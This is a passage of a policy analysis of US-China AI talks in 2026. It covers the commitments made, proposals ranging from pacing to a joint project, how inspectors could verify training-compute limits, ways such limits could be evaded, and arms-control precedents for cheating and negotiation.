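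Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official in these talks, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

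This military understanding is the most specific of the promises, but according to VOA, it appears in no written statement from the meeting. The leaders did put other things in writing that day, including a declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

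Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. If one approval is enough, software could choose hundreds of targets. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
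|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both governments' September statements | Any duty to act on the talks |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September statements | A definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech of 10 November | An agreed text |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's interview of 20 November | An agreed text, definitions and monitoring |
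| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's press briefing of 20 November | Any details |

None of these commitments is a treaty, so either government could drop them without breaking international law. The presidents will have another chance to put more in writing at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

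### What each side has ruled out

In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, though tests suggest four to nine months. He added that a leading country doesn't "open it up". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, accepted dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

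In Shenzhen Trump opposed "globalist regulation", and a day later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. He would still reject a deal that he thought would slow AI development.

China has not offered to slow down either. Its foreign ministry attacked Dario Amodei's proposal for pacing, and Xi did not mention slower development in his remarks about human control. Beijing more urgently wants relief from American chip controls, which Washington tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls".

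An agreement both governments could sign would therefore probably be bilateral, and it would have to offer China something better than staying behind America permanently.

### Proposals from shared research to a joint project

Research that makes AI safer without making it more capable is the easiest to share, because neither country would need to check what the other did with it. Testing methods are slightly harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can hack a bank also shows developers what to train for.

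Warning another country about an incident requires a government to admit an embarrassing failure. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents whose effects might cross borders. A similar rule could give a government 72 hours to report that an AI agent from one of its laboratories had broken into a computer in the other country.

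The channel would also work only if both governments answered calls on it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Agreed pacing is the least demanding proposal that would require either country to give up any capability. Employees of American AI companies called for it in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Governments could cap training compute, limit automated research or require tests before a developer trains a bigger model. In the most hopeful version, which the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described in October 2025 as "Plan A", an international agreement would be strong enough to end most of the racing and allow a slowdown of perhaps ten years, with heavy spending on safety and security. That is far longer than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

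A moratorium would stop the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute called for one in October 2025, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. They also quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which objected that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection does not apply to a mutual moratorium, which can be stable in formal models if both governments fear disaster enough. But a mutual moratorium needs a line between superintelligence and ordinary AI that inspectors can check, and training compute, the measure usually proposed, is only a rough guide to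 capability.

The most demanding proposal is for countries to build the most advanced AI together. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested that such a project could learn from Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964. An American company held about 61 per cent of Intelsat at first, and other countries joined because a minority share was better than having no satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out and later founded a rival organisation, so Intelsat is a better model for a project between America and its allies than for one between America and China. A project that included both countries would end the race between them, but each would learn the other's best methods, and the project's leaders would have more power than any company has today.

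### How inspectors could check a limit

Suppose that the two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the threshold in California's law. Inspectors could check this in five steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Each country declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors compare the declarations with the records of chip factories and memory suppliers.
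2. **Find the data centres.** A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity companies have records of its consumption.
3. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors examine a random sample of chips at each declared site for signs of a banned training run.
4. **Visit other sites.** If a building uses suspicious amounts of power, inspectors can demand to see it at short notice.
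5. **Talk to the staff.** Inspectors interview engineers in private, and both countries promise to protect anyone who reports a violation.

The third step is the hardest, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Power use gives some evidence, since training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks while customer demand rises and falls during the day, but a developer could disguise the difference. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more reliable method. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of its training runs. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a few chips and rerun small parts of the logged training to see whether the results matched. A fingerprint that matched nothing in the log would suggest a secret run.

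Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for a secret run, and inspectors examine n chips at random, they find at least one of the chips used in the run with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When the secret run uses 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A sample of 300 is enough however many chips the site has, but the method only covers chips that the developer has declared.

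Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets. The two countries could reduce this risk by jointly building a computer that reruns part of the training, reports only whether the result matches the log and then erases everything. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help monitor arms control agreements, although each government would first have to trust it.

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and his co-authors identified six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or seriously tested. A government that may want an agreement in a few years should therefore fund the building and testing now.

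### What could escape detection

Smuggled chips are the most obvious gap, because Chinese companies would have to admit having them before inspectors could count them. American inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips, which Beijing would be reluctant to give.

A developer could split a training run among several small sites, or improve an existing model instead of training a new one. In the later stages of training, much of the work is generating answers and rewarding good ones, which looks a lot like serving customers.

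Better methods are the biggest long-term problem, because they reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. The table below illustrates this, assuming that methods improve threefold a year, as Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated, and that an H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Years of better methods | Calculations needed for the same model | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
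|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 15 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |

A 400-megawatt data centre is very hard to hide, but a 5-megawatt one could fit in an ordinary warehouse, and newer chips would make it smaller still. To keep up with better chips and methods, the two countries would have to lower the limit every year, and inspectors would have to watch more and more ordinary businesses. The countries could also restrict research on better methods, but that would be far more intrusive and much harder to check. A limit on compute could therefore hold for some years but probably not for decades, though methods might improve more slowly if fewer laboratories had the compute to test them.

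### Whether China would cheat

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest precedent for distrust. It signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

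The convention did not provide for inspections, so the Soviet leaders took little risk in breaking it. A laboratory that makes anthrax also looks much like one that makes vaccines. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

Nuclear treaties with inspections have a better record. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had inspectors watching a missile factory in the other's country. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Under the New START treaty, the two countries carried out 328 inspections, and both met its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in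 2018. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them.

Inspectors can also miss a lot if they see only what a government chooses to show them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering its secret weapons programme, part of which was in other buildings at a site they visited. An AI agreement would therefore need the short-notice visits in the fourth step.

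China would have reason to keep an agreement if it expected inspectors to catch it cheating. Suppose that cheating brings a gain G if nobody notices and a loss L if somebody does. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below G/(G + L). If the gain is three times the loss, inspectors must catch cheating more than 75 per cent of the time. If the two are equal, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The United States can increase the loss by staying ready to resume development quickly, so that China would gain little from cheating before the race restarted. Some strategists would also threaten sabotage, though this would be dangerous.

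Large training runs are currently like missiles in that both need big, expensive equipment that other countries can find and count. As better methods shrink the equipment, training runs will become harder to detect, like work on biological weapons. A dozen hidden missiles would hardly change the balance between two countries with 1,550 warheads each, but one hidden training run might change it if a few months' lead in superintelligence can be decisive. Anyone who believes such a lead can be decisive needs near-perfect verification, while anyone who expects a long contest can accept inspections that usually catch a cheat within a few months.

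The same reasoning applies to the understanding on military decisions, which is much harder to verify than a limit on training. A human officer and a computer can give the same order, so an inspector examining a weapon would not know which had given it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Commanders under pressure might approve whatever the machine recommended. The promise may still be useful guidance for each country's officers, but neither country could rely on the other to keep it.

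### Whether a lead helps a negotiator

A country that is ahead can wait for a good offer, and it has more to trade. The country behind may also accept limits because it expects to lose an unrestrained race. Bessent says that American laboratories need their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, but that competition does not affect the two countries' understanding on military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

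But the follower may refuse any deal that keeps it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. America would give up its bombs only after the control system was in place. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans were still armed. It tested its first bomb in 1949. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

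A country that is behind will sometimes accept a lower limit than its rival's if it gets something in return. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five that the United States could have. In exchange, the United States promised not to build new fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines. The limits held for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented them, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

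The form of a limit therefore matters as much as its strictness. If both countries agree to slow down at the same rate, America stays about seven months ahead, which is what Chinese critics mean by locking in an advantage. If they agree on a ceiling at the present American level, China can reach it in perhaps six or seven months, and America would lose its lead in models. That should make a ceiling easier for China to accept. It should also be less dangerous for America than it sounds, because America would keep most of its lead in computing power and could pull ahead again if the agreement collapsed.

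Washington could offer to sell China registered chips in exchange for inspections. Inspectors could count chips that China buys openly more easily than smuggled ones or those that Huawei makes. China would keep the chips if the agreement failed, so the United States should sell them in small batches, and release each batch only after inspectors have accounted for the previous one.
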